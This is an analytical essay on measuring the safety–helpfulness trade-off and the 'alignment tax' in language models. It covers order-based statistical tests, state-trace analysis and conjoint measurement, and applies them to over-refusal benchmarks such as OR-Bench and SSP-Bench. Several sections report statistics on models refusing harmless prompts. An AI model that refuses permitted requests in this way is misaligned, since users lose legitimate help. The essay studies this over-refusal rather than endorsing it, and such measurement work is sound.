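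| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At an angle of zero the formula reduces to Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so safety and capability rise together, and the best model on one axis is also the best on the other. Young calls this an unavoidable trade-off, but the one-for-one conflict is at 180°, where Δ*S* = −Δ*C*. Because the tax rate uses the squared cosine, it is the same at 60° and 120°, even though maximum safety raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. For any angle below 90°, every model on the frontier is better than the original on both axes.

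We could fix the zero-angle case by reading Δ*C* as capability *lost*, but that would reverse another of Young's results, a "negative tax" where improving capability helps improve safety. The simplest correction is to report the cosine with its sign.

Young's ellipse also implies that the first small gain in safety gives up almost no capability, if it starts from the most capable point on the frontier rather than from the original model. This property still holds after smooth relabelling, but it isn't strong evidence for an ellipse, because any frontier that is smooth and rounded at that point has it too.

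### From angles to benchmark scores

Both axes of the ellipse are distances in activation space, so the theory needs a rule that connects these distances to published scores. For a small change, a benchmark score changes by Δ*C* times the benchmark's sensitivity, which is the number of points it gains per unit of movement in its capability direction. Young's definition of the capability direction leaves out this sensitivity. Two benchmarks that are both at 120° to safety therefore have the same tax rate, but if their sensitivities are 10 and 30 points, maximum safety lowers the first score by 5 points and the second by 15.

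One advantage of this is that the angle doesn't depend on the benchmark's units, because a smooth relabelling of a benchmark changes its sensitivity but not its direction. The angle does depend on how we measure distance between activations. Young allows for a training penalty that is stricter in some directions than in others, and corrects for it by rescaling the activations before measuring angles. If moving at right angles to the safety direction uses up the budget twice as fast as moving along it, an angle of 120° becomes 139°, and the tax rate rises from 0.25 to 0.57.

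One of Young's comparisons with existing results is also weak because it doesn't connect the predicted quantity to the measured one. Mou and colleagues reported in 2025 that a restricted kind of safety training reduced capability by no more than about 1%. Young calculates that if the training can change only 8 of 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap with a capability is 8/4,096, or 0.2%, and calls the two figures consistent. But 0.2% is the square of a length in activation space, and the length is about 4.4%. Neither number tells us how many benchmark points a model will lose. Young doesn't count such findings as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too.

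### The tests that Young proposes

Young's paper has no experiments, and its predictions appear to be untested. The comparisons needed to test them vary considerably from one prediction to another.

| Prediction | What a test compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tax on some tasks shrinks as models get wider, and on others it levels off | Losses on one benchmark, from different original models | Equal units along that benchmark |
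| Tasks with higher tax rates lose more | Losses on unlike benchmarks, from one original model | A common unit for all the benchmarks |
| Averaging a model's weights before and after alignment is good but not optimal | Two models on the same two benchmarks | Order, if another model within the budget dominates the averaged one |
| Holding some capabilities fixed eases a conflict between two safety aims | The same two safety scores with and without the restriction | Order, if the scores keep their original units |

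The prediction about width comes from the idea that a model has to pack many features into a limited number of dimensions. Some capabilities share features with safety because of the nature of the tasks. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of the reader as manipulation. Other capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, and for one such task the expected tax rate is 1/*d* in a model with *d* dimensions. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions should therefore cut the accidental tax rate to a quarter. The typical loss of capability depends on the cosine rather than its square, so it should only halve, from 1/64 of the distance moved to 1/128.

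Suppose alignment lowers a narrow model's benchmark score from 60% to 57% and a wide model's from 90% to 88%. The alignment tax falls from 3 to 2 when measured in points, which suggests an accidental overlap, but rises from 0.12 to 0.20 when measured in log-odds. Testers could avoid this dependence on the scale by measuring the angles in each model, but that would test how angles change with width rather than how many points alignment lowers the score.

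Young also expects reasoning to suffer more than other abilities because its tax rate is higher. To test this, we would first have to measure how sensitive each benchmark is to movement.

The prediction about weight averaging can be stated without units for safety or helpfulness. An averaged model lies only part of the way from the original model to the aligned one, so it leaves some of the budget unused. Unless the directions that improve safety and helpfulness are exactly opposed, another small change to the weights could improve both scores. The theory therefore implies that some model within the same budget dominates the averaged one.

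Even without a test, there is a problem with Young's advice to hold certain capabilities fixed. Suppose two safety aims are at right angles, and a capability has a cosine of 0.6 with one and −0.6 with the other. According to Young, fixing this capability improves the trade-off between the aims, and the largest equal gain on both does rise from 0.71 to 0.88. But Young divides each gain by the maximum achievable for that aim, and fixing the capability lowers this maximum from 1 to 0.8. In the original units, the equal gain is still 0.88 × 0.8, or 0.71. A restriction can't create new options, so the restricted models can never dominate the best unrestricted ones.

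### Stating the link

A theorist who wants to predict a curve can state the link between the theory's variable and the score before seeing the results. Xu and colleagues do this when they define preference and utility as log-odds. Suppose we use the same link for refusals, and the theory is that log-odds rise in proportion to steering strength. If a model refuses 25% of harmful requests at strength 0 and 47.5% at strength 1, it should refuse about 71% at strength 2 and 87% at strength 3. A measured rate of 60% at strength 2 would count against the theory. Without a stated link, we could always find a scale on which 25%, 47.5% and 60% are evenly spaced, so any set of rising rates would fit the theory.

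The link needs independent support, because a prediction may fail when the link is wrong even if the theory is right. One check is to set the link using one behaviour and then use it unchanged to predict the results for another. Wolf and colleagues' theorem would also need an upper limit on alignment, since it currently permits any rise faster than the bound.

We can instead derive a prediction that holds for any increasing link between movement along a benchmark's capability direction and points on that benchmark. Young's theory gives one if we keep the benchmark fixed and vary the kind of safety training. Suppose a developer makes four safety updates to the same model, each moving the activations by the same small distance in its own safety direction. The cosines between these directions and the capability direction are −0.6, −0.3, 0 and 0.2. The four updated models should score in that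 order, from lowest to highest. There are 24 possible orders, so a random guess would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. The developer can repeat the test on a second benchmark without assuming that its points are worth the same.

Under the packing idea, angles above and below 90° are equally likely for benchmarks that overlap with safety only by accident, so small safety updates should raise about as many of these scores as they lower. If the theory were right and the benchmarks were independent, there would be only a 2% chance of at least 15 out of 20 such scores falling. These tests could refute Young's account of directions without any assumption about units. Passing them wouldn't show that the frontier is an ellipse, because a theory with the same directions but a different limit on movement would predict the same order.

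## Trade-off predictions that order alone can test

Ordinary claims about the trade-off lead to several predictions that hold under every increasing relabelling of the axes, even without a theory of activations.

| Prediction | Data needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer models tend to be less helpful | Both scores for many models | A rank correlation of zero or above |
| All models lie on one falling curve | Both scores for any set of models | One model that beats another on both axes |
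| Method X's frontier lies outside method Y's | Several training settings for each method | A Y model that dominates a model on X's frontier |
| No model is both as safe as P and as helpful as Q | Scores for P, Q and the other models | One model that is |
| The alignment tax is at most 10% of compute | Untreated models trained with different amounts of compute | An untreated model with less than 90% of the compute that is at least as helpful |
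| Successive generations share one trade-off | Several models from each of at least three generations | A failure of double cancellation, a condition explained below |

All six hold under any model-level rescaling, but not necessarily under item-level rescaling. The prediction about the tax also uses amounts of compute.

### Safer models tend to be less helpful

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If *n* models have no tied scores, and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two axes, the correlation is

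1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for safety rank 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1 for helpfulness. The squared differences add up to 38, so the correlation is −0.9. If the two rankings were unrelated, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, and five of them (about 4%) would give −0.9 or lower. With three models, even a perfect reversal would have a 1 in 6 probability of occurring by chance.

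In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured this correlation for 32 models from eight families. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still sound dangerous, and kept those that a panel of three models judged safe. The rank correlation between how often models refused about 1,000 of the hardest harmless prompts and how often they refused 600 toxic ones was 0.89. If we count refusing toxic prompts as safety and answering harmless ones as helpfulness, the correlation between safety and helpfulness is −0.89.

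The choice of prompts may exaggerate this. The hard set consists of harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of them, compared with 73% of the full set of 80,000. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this selection raises the refusal rates of the Claude models, which were also among the safest they tested.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports a similar correlation between safety and over-refusal, 0.836, in newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Its system writes new test prompts on demand, drawing on documented AI incidents for harmful requests and on Wikipedia for harmless ones. The published scores give a correlation of 0.836 if we leave out the four models in Google's Gemma 3 family, and 0.76 if we include all 24 models.

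Different tests of the same 24 models give very different correlations.

| Safety score | Helpfulness score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to new harmful prompts | Compliance with new harmless prompts | −0.76 |
| Average of nine older tests | Compliance on older tests of over-refusal | −0.06 |
| Safe responses to new harmful prompts | Factual questions without a false answer | −0.16 |

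The older safety average combines seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that scan its output for harmful language. Deniz and colleagues show that the two kinds of test measure different things. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, responded safely to 98% to 99% of the new harmful prompts but scored only about 42% on one of the output scans. The models' ranking on the nine-test average is almost unrelated to their ranking on the new prompts, while their ranking on the average of the seven refusal tests matches it fairly well.

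The last correlation in the table is small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't show that safer models know less. It supports the narrower prediction that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.

Random errors in the scores usually pull a rank correlation towards zero, because they reorder models with similar scores. Five of the 24 models are versions of Qwen 3.5 with nearly the same scores, so a tester should resample whole families of models, as with families of prompts.

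A correlation across models also doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model safer. Cui and colleagues tested this by instructing four models to be helpful and safe. All four then refused more of both the toxic and the harmless prompts. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 percentage points on toxic prompts and 10 on harmless ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose by about 35 and 55. The direction of these changes is evidence for a trade-off, regardless of the units used to measure safety and helpfulness.

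### All models lie on one falling curve

A stronger claim is that models differ only in how cautious they are. If *a* is a model's caution, then

safety = *f*(*a*) and helpfulness = *g*(*a*),

where *f* never falls as caution increases and *g* never rises. A more cautious model can't be less safe, and it can't be more helpful. If one model beats another on both axes, no value of *a* for each model can explain their scores, whatever the shapes of *f* and *g*. A tie on one axis isn't enough to refute the claim, because one of the curves might be flat there.

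Psychologists call this kind of test *state-trace analysis*. Donald Bamber introduced it in 1979 to test whether one hidden variable, such as the strength of a memory, could explain scores on two tasks. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) illustrates it with car journeys. If speed is constant, a longer journey always takes more time, so one variable accounts for both distance and time. If a traffic jam makes the shorter of two journeys take more time, we need a second variable.

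In Titz's numerical example, moving one of six points rules out a single variable but lowers the ordinary correlation only from 0.96 to 0.89. Safety and over-refusal can likewise be highly correlated despite clear exceptions. In *OR-Bench*, GPT-4 Turbo did better than Llama 3 70B on both, by far more than chance could explain. It refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts and complied with 3.5% of the toxic ones, while Llama 3 70B refused 37.7% and complied with 21.3%.

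In Deniz and colleagues' data, the safer model complies less in 209 of the 276 pairs, and one model dominates the other in the remaining 67. That is a strong tendency, but the 67 exceptions are inconsistent with the "single-axis" pattern of refusal and compliance the authors describe, if the phrase is taken literally. For example, Claude 4.5 responded safely to 93.2% of harmful prompts and complied with 96.8% of harmless ones, compared with 86.7% and 89.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The lead in safety is about 6.5 standard errors if we treat the 1,768 harmful prompts as independent, and the lead in compliance would be about 3 even with only 200 harmless prompts.

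A plausible second variable is how well a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that is better at this can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. State-trace analysis shows only that caution alone doesn't explain the scores, or that caution doesn't affect them in the way we assumed, so it can't identify the second variable.

### What a falling curve leaves open

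Finding no dominated pair doesn't prove that there is only one hidden variable, because two variables may happen to move together in the conditions tested (Sadil, Cowell and Huber, 2019, *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity*). Sadil, Cowell and Huber describe a well-known study of people's judgements about their own memory, in which two groups of results each lay on a rising curve. When other researchers analysed all the conditions together, the points did not lie on a single curve.

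The model families in *SSP-Bench* show a similar pattern. The three Grok models lie on one falling curve, from Grok 3 with 72.0% for safety and 98.4% for compliance to Grok 4 with 68.6% and 99.6%. The four Gemma 3 models nearly form a falling curve of their own, and the one exception is well within sampling error. But Gemma 3 27B, with 85.5% and 99.7%, scores higher than all three Grok models on both axes. A developer who tested only one family could easily mistake its curve for a general law. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of how people recognize faces, recommends repeating the analysis on the same data with a different grouping factor, because if several variables produced the curve, the regrouped points may no longer lie on a single one.

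Training that improves safety and leaves helpfulness unchanged also does not show that there are two hidden variables. Helpfulness may be near its ceiling, where a change in caution makes no visible difference. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* explains that a factor affecting one task but not another is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for several hidden variables.

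We can use the same method to check whether an axis measures a single thing. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their reward models on several kinds of helpfulness. On an easy test of following instructions, models trained on helpfulness picked the better answer in 87% of pairs, and models trained on harmlessness did so in 18%. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, the helpfulness models scored 23% and the harmlessness models 65%. The order reverses, so a single variable called "helpfulness" can't raise scores on both tests. A study that averages such tests into one axis could find a positive or a negative trade-off, depending on its mix of tests.

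### Testing the curve under noise

Kalish, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical test of the equality of latent orders*, developed a test for the whole set of points. For a falling curve, it works as follows:

1. Find the scores closest to the measured ones that would put every model on one falling curve, giving less weight to scores with larger errors.
2. Add up the squared distances between the measured and fitted scores.
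3. Resample the data under the assumption that the curve is real, and count how often the misfit is at least as large.

With two models, the test uses the same information as the two-part test for one dominance claim. In the earlier example, model A led by 2.05 standard errors in safety and 1.12 in helpfulness. The nearest falling arrangement gives both models the same helpfulness, because equalizing helpfulness takes a smaller change, relative to the errors, than equalizing safety. The misfit is 1.12², or 1.25, so the test does not reject the curve. With many models, one such test avoids a separate correction for every pair.

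Noise turns a thin curve into a band. In the simulations in *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, a single variable produced *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. With two variables, the band widened as the variables became less closely related, and the *p*-values tended to be low.

Sadil and colleagues warn that most versions of the test assume that errors on the two scores are independent. This may be false for language models. A model that happens to come out of training more cautious will probably be a little safer and a little less helpful than the average model trained at the same setting. When one score generally falls as the other rises, accounting for such negatively related errors makes real departures from the curve easier to detect. A developer would need several training runs per setting to estimate how the errors are related.

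The test is weak when it includes only a few models. Even ten models may fit a falling curve because they all come from one family, so a stronger test would include models that differ in size, training method and developer.

### One frontier outside another, or two that cross

Suppose two training methods each produce three models.

| Setting | Method X: helpfulness, safety | Method Y: helpfulness, safety |
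|---|---|---|
| Light | 90, 60 | 85, 55 |
| Medium | 80, 80 | 75, 75 |
| Strict | 60, 90 | 50, 85 |

Each Y model is worse on both axes than the X model with the same setting, so X's frontier lies outside Y's. If Y's strict model had scored 65 and 92, it would dominate X's strict model, while X's other models would still dominate their Y counterparts. The frontiers would then cross, and X would be better for a developer who wants more helpfulness and Y for one who wants more safety. Changing the scales would not remove the crossing, provided the change preserves the order of scores and is the same for both methods.

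Psychologists draw a similar distinction between kinds of *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose safety training lowers a small model's helpfulness from 80 to 60 and a large model's from 90 to 80. The small model seems to lose twice as much, but if we relabel 60, 80 and 90 as 0, 1 and 2, both models lose 1. Geoffrey Loftus warned about such cases in 1978, and *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* repeats his point that rescaling can create or remove an interaction unless the lines on its graph cross. If the large model had instead fallen from 90 to 55, it would have started above the small model and ended below it, and any relabelling that keeps the scores in order would preserve that reversal.

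The *SSP-Bench* scores include examples of three possible results. Gemma 3's frontier lies outside Grok's because Gemma 3 27B scores higher on both axes than every Grok model. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 can't be compared this way because every Qwen model is safer but complies less often than every Gemma 3 model. The frontiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models appear to cross. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B dominates Claude 3.5 at the safe end, and Claude 4.5 dominates GPT-4o at the compliant end.

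But that crossing isn't established, because GPT-OSS 120B leads Claude 3.5 in safety by only 0.1 points, less than half a standard error. To show a crossing, a model from each method must dominate a model from the other, which takes four one-sided tests. If the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, all four will pass 41% of the time. Showing that three models from one method dominate three from another takes six tests, which would all pass 26% of the time under the same assumptions.

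Training a method at only a few settings also leaves gaps in its frontier. Suppose method X has models at (90, 60) and (80, 80), and method Y has one at (85, 70). Neither X model dominates Y's model. If X's frontier is a continuous falling curve, it passes through the rectangle between its two models, but order alone can't show whether it passes above or below Y's model. Drawing a straight line between the two X models would rely on the sizes of score differences, not just their order. The developer can instead train X at a setting between the two already used, which either settles the question or makes the rectangle smaller.

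### Meeting two thresholds set by reference models

A prediction can use existing models as thresholds, such as "no model on this test is both as safe as GPT-5 and as compliant as Claude 4.5". In *SSP-Bench*, GPT-5 scores 96.9% for safety and Claude 4.5 scores 96.8% for compliance. None of the 24 models matches both scores, so the prediction holds for this set. It fails with Phi-4 as the safety threshold and Grok 4.1 as the compliance threshold, because Gemma 3 4B is safer than Phi-4 (91.4% against 86.7%) and more compliant than Grok 4.1 (99.6% against 99.4%).

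The two reference models should trade off against each other, because otherwise one of them already meets both thresholds. This happens on the older tests that Deniz and colleagues used, where GPT-5 complied with more harmless prompts than Claude 4.5, so the prediction must name the tests as well as the models.

A single model that meets both thresholds refutes the claim that no model can. A claim that some model will meet them is harder to refute, because a better model may always appear later. It becomes testable if it includes a date and a list of eligible models, such as all those on a particular leaderboard at the end of next year. Testers also need to rerun the reference models whenever the prompts change. Downloadable models make better references, since a company can alter or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

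Noise matters more when there are many candidates. Suppose 20 models easily meet the helpfulness threshold but are all one standard error short of the safety threshold. Each has a 16% chance of reaching it by luck, so there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A tester can guard against this by testing the apparent winner again on fresh prompts. Few candidates create the opposite problem, because failing to find a model that meets both thresholds means very little.

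### Measuring the tax in compute

We can measure the size of the alignment tax without units of helpfulness if we use compute as the unit instead. A developer trains a model with compute *C* and then gives it safety training. The developer also trains several untreated models with less compute and finds the one that is exactly as helpful as the treated model. If that model used compute *c*, the tax is

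1 − *c*/*C*.

In an invented example, the treated model uses all the available compute and has a helpfulness score of 70.

| Compute for the untreated model | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| 40% | 61 |
| 60% | 66 |
| 80% | 70 |
| 100% | 73 |

The untreated model reaches the same helpfulness score as the treated one with 80% of the compute, so the tax is 20%. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms wouldn't change this, because equal scores would remain equal.

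If the treated model had scored 68, no untreated model in the table would match it. The order of the scores would still show that a matching model needs between 60% and 80% of the compute, so the tax would be between 20% and 40%. The developer could narrow this range by training another untreated model with 70% of the compute.

The method makes several assumptions:

1. More compute always makes the untreated models more helpful. Otherwise, several amounts of compute might match the same score.
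2. The untreated models follow the same recipe as the treated one, except for the safety training. They still need training to follow instructions, because otherwise the comparison would include the effects of that as well.
3. The developer states whether *C* includes the compute used for the safety training itself.
4. The helpfulness test has no ceiling in the relevant range.

Models of different sizes can be hard to tell apart when their scores are near the maximum. The Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters both complied with 99.6% of the harmless prompts in *SSP-Bench*, so a treated model with that score could match either. The share of factual questions without a false answer, by contrast, rose steadily with size, from 46.4% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 85.6% for the largest.

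The tax is a percentage of compute, so we can compare it across benchmarks. If safety training sets a model back by 30% of its compute in mathematics and 10% in coding, the setback is larger in mathematics by this measure, whatever a point on either test is worth. Users may still mind the loss in coding more. Making up the loss takes a larger percentage of additional compute than the tax itself. If a treated model always matches an untreated one with 80% of its compute, the tax is 20%, but the developer needs 1/0.8, or 1.25 times as much compute, an increase of 25%.

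Estimates of this kind seem rare. Converting a tax in benchmark points into compute would require scores from a series of untreated models. Training such a series is expensive, though a developer that already trains small models to plan a large one might be able to reuse them.

Small errors in measuring helpfulness can produce large errors in the estimated tax. With 1,000 tasks per model and scores near 70%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2 points. In the table, going from 80% to 100% of the compute adds only 3 points, so an error of 2 points changes the estimated tax by about 10 to 14 percentage points. If the estimate is 20%, the true tax could easily be 5% or 35%. Using the same tasks for every model would reduce this error.

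### Several generations share one trade-off

A developer may claim that each new generation of models moves the frontier outward while the trade-off itself stays the same. To test this with order alone, we ask whether one relabelling of each axis can turn all the generations' frontiers into parallel straight lines. In symbols, there must be increasing functions *f* and *g*, the same for every generation, such that every model on a generation's frontier satisfies

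*f*(helpfulness) + *g*(safety) = *k*,

where *k* is larger for later generations.

This is a case of *additive conjoint measurement*, which Luce and Tukey introduced in 1964. The method starts with an ordering of combinations of attributes and tries to assign a number to each level of each attribute so that the sums give the same order (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2004, *Preferences for multi-attributed alternatives*). Here, the attributes are helpfulness and safety, and a combination ranks higher if it lies on a frontier further out.

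The ordering must satisfy a condition called *double cancellation*. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be levels of helpfulness, and *x*, *y* and *z* levels of safety. If

- (*a*, *y*) ranks at least as high as (*b*, *x*), and
- (*b*, *z*) ranks at least as high as (*c*, *y*),

then (*a*, *z*) must rank at least as high as (*c*, *x*). To see why, we write the first two comparisons as sums:

*f*(*a*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*x*)

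*f*(*b*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*y*).

When we add them, *f*(*b*) and *g*(*y*) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving *f*(*a*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*x*).

### Three frontiers that no relabelling can straighten

Here are three invented generations. Each row gives the safety of the generation's best model at three levels of helpfulness.

| Generation | Helpfulness 60 | Helpfulness 70 | Helpfulness 80 |
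|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| Middle | 75 | 62 | 45 |
| Newest | 85 | 75 | 60 |

The frontiers are nested, because safety rises from one generation to the next at every level of helpfulness. But they don't share one trade-off:

1. The oldest frontier contains (60, 60) and (70, 50), so these must have the same total.
2. The newest frontier contains (70, 75) and (80, 60), so these must also have the same total.
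3. By double cancellation in both directions, (60, 75) and (80, 50) must have the same total.
4. The middle frontier contains (60, 75), so it should also contain (80, 50). Instead it contains (80, 45), which is less safe at the same helpfulness and must have a lower total.

No relabelling can fix this. If the middle generation's most helpful model had scored 50 for safety instead of 45, the following labels would work.

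| Axis | Original scores | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 60, 70, 80 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Safety | 35, 50, 60, 62, 75, 85 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Every model in the oldest generation would then have a total of 3, every model in the middle one 5, and every model in the newest one 6.

### Why two frontiers never resist

With only two generations, a relabelling always exists if both frontiers are continuous, strictly falling curves that never touch. To construct it in steps, we start from any model on the outer frontier and find the point on the inner frontier with the same safety. That point is less helpful, and the two relabelled levels of helpfulness must differ by exactly the gap between the frontiers' totals, which we can call one unit.

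In the table, the newest generation has a safety of 60 at helpfulness 80, and the oldest has the same safety at helpfulness 60. The new labels for helpfulness 60 and 80 must therefore be one unit apart. Repeating the step from helpfulness 60 gives a lower level of helpfulness, whose label must be another unit down, and so on until the frontiers no longer share a level of safety.

We can choose any labels that rise continuously by one unit between the first two helpfulness levels. The same steps then extend those labels to the rest of the helpfulness axis. These steps preserve the order of helpfulness levels, because a more helpful starting point on the outer frontier always leads to a more helpful point on the inner one. We then label each safety level so that the total of the two labels is constant along the inner frontier, which makes the total one unit higher everywhere on the outer frontier.

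Two frontiers that share even one point can't become separate parallel lines, because they would have the same total at that point. A crossing therefore refutes a shared trade-off between two generations, but the absence of a crossing isn't evidence for one. A third frontier makes the claim testable because the first two already determine how far apart certain labels must be, and the third may not fit those distances.

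### What the test needs in practice

Real models won't exactly match the convenient scores of the invented generations, but the claim can still fail if the mismatches strengthen the contradiction. For example, if the oldest generation's model at helpfulness 70 had a safety score of 52 instead of 50, the middle frontier would have to reach (80, 52), which is even further from its actual safety score of 45. In general, a computer can search for increasing labels that satisfy all the equations at once, and the claim fails if there are none.

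With few models, such labels usually exist whether or not the generations share a trade-off. *SSP-Bench* contains only one point each for Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, three versions of one developer's model, so none of them has a curve to straighten. To test for a shared trade-off, a developer would need to train each generation at several levels of caution and choose settings that give similar scores across generations.

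Noise can make a true claim fail this test. If each safety score comes from 1,000 prompts, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap between 45 and 50 in the example is then about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, ignoring errors in the other scores the argument uses. A tester should fit the closest shared trade-off and resample the data, as in the test for one falling curve, rather than reject the claim because the exact equations have no solution.
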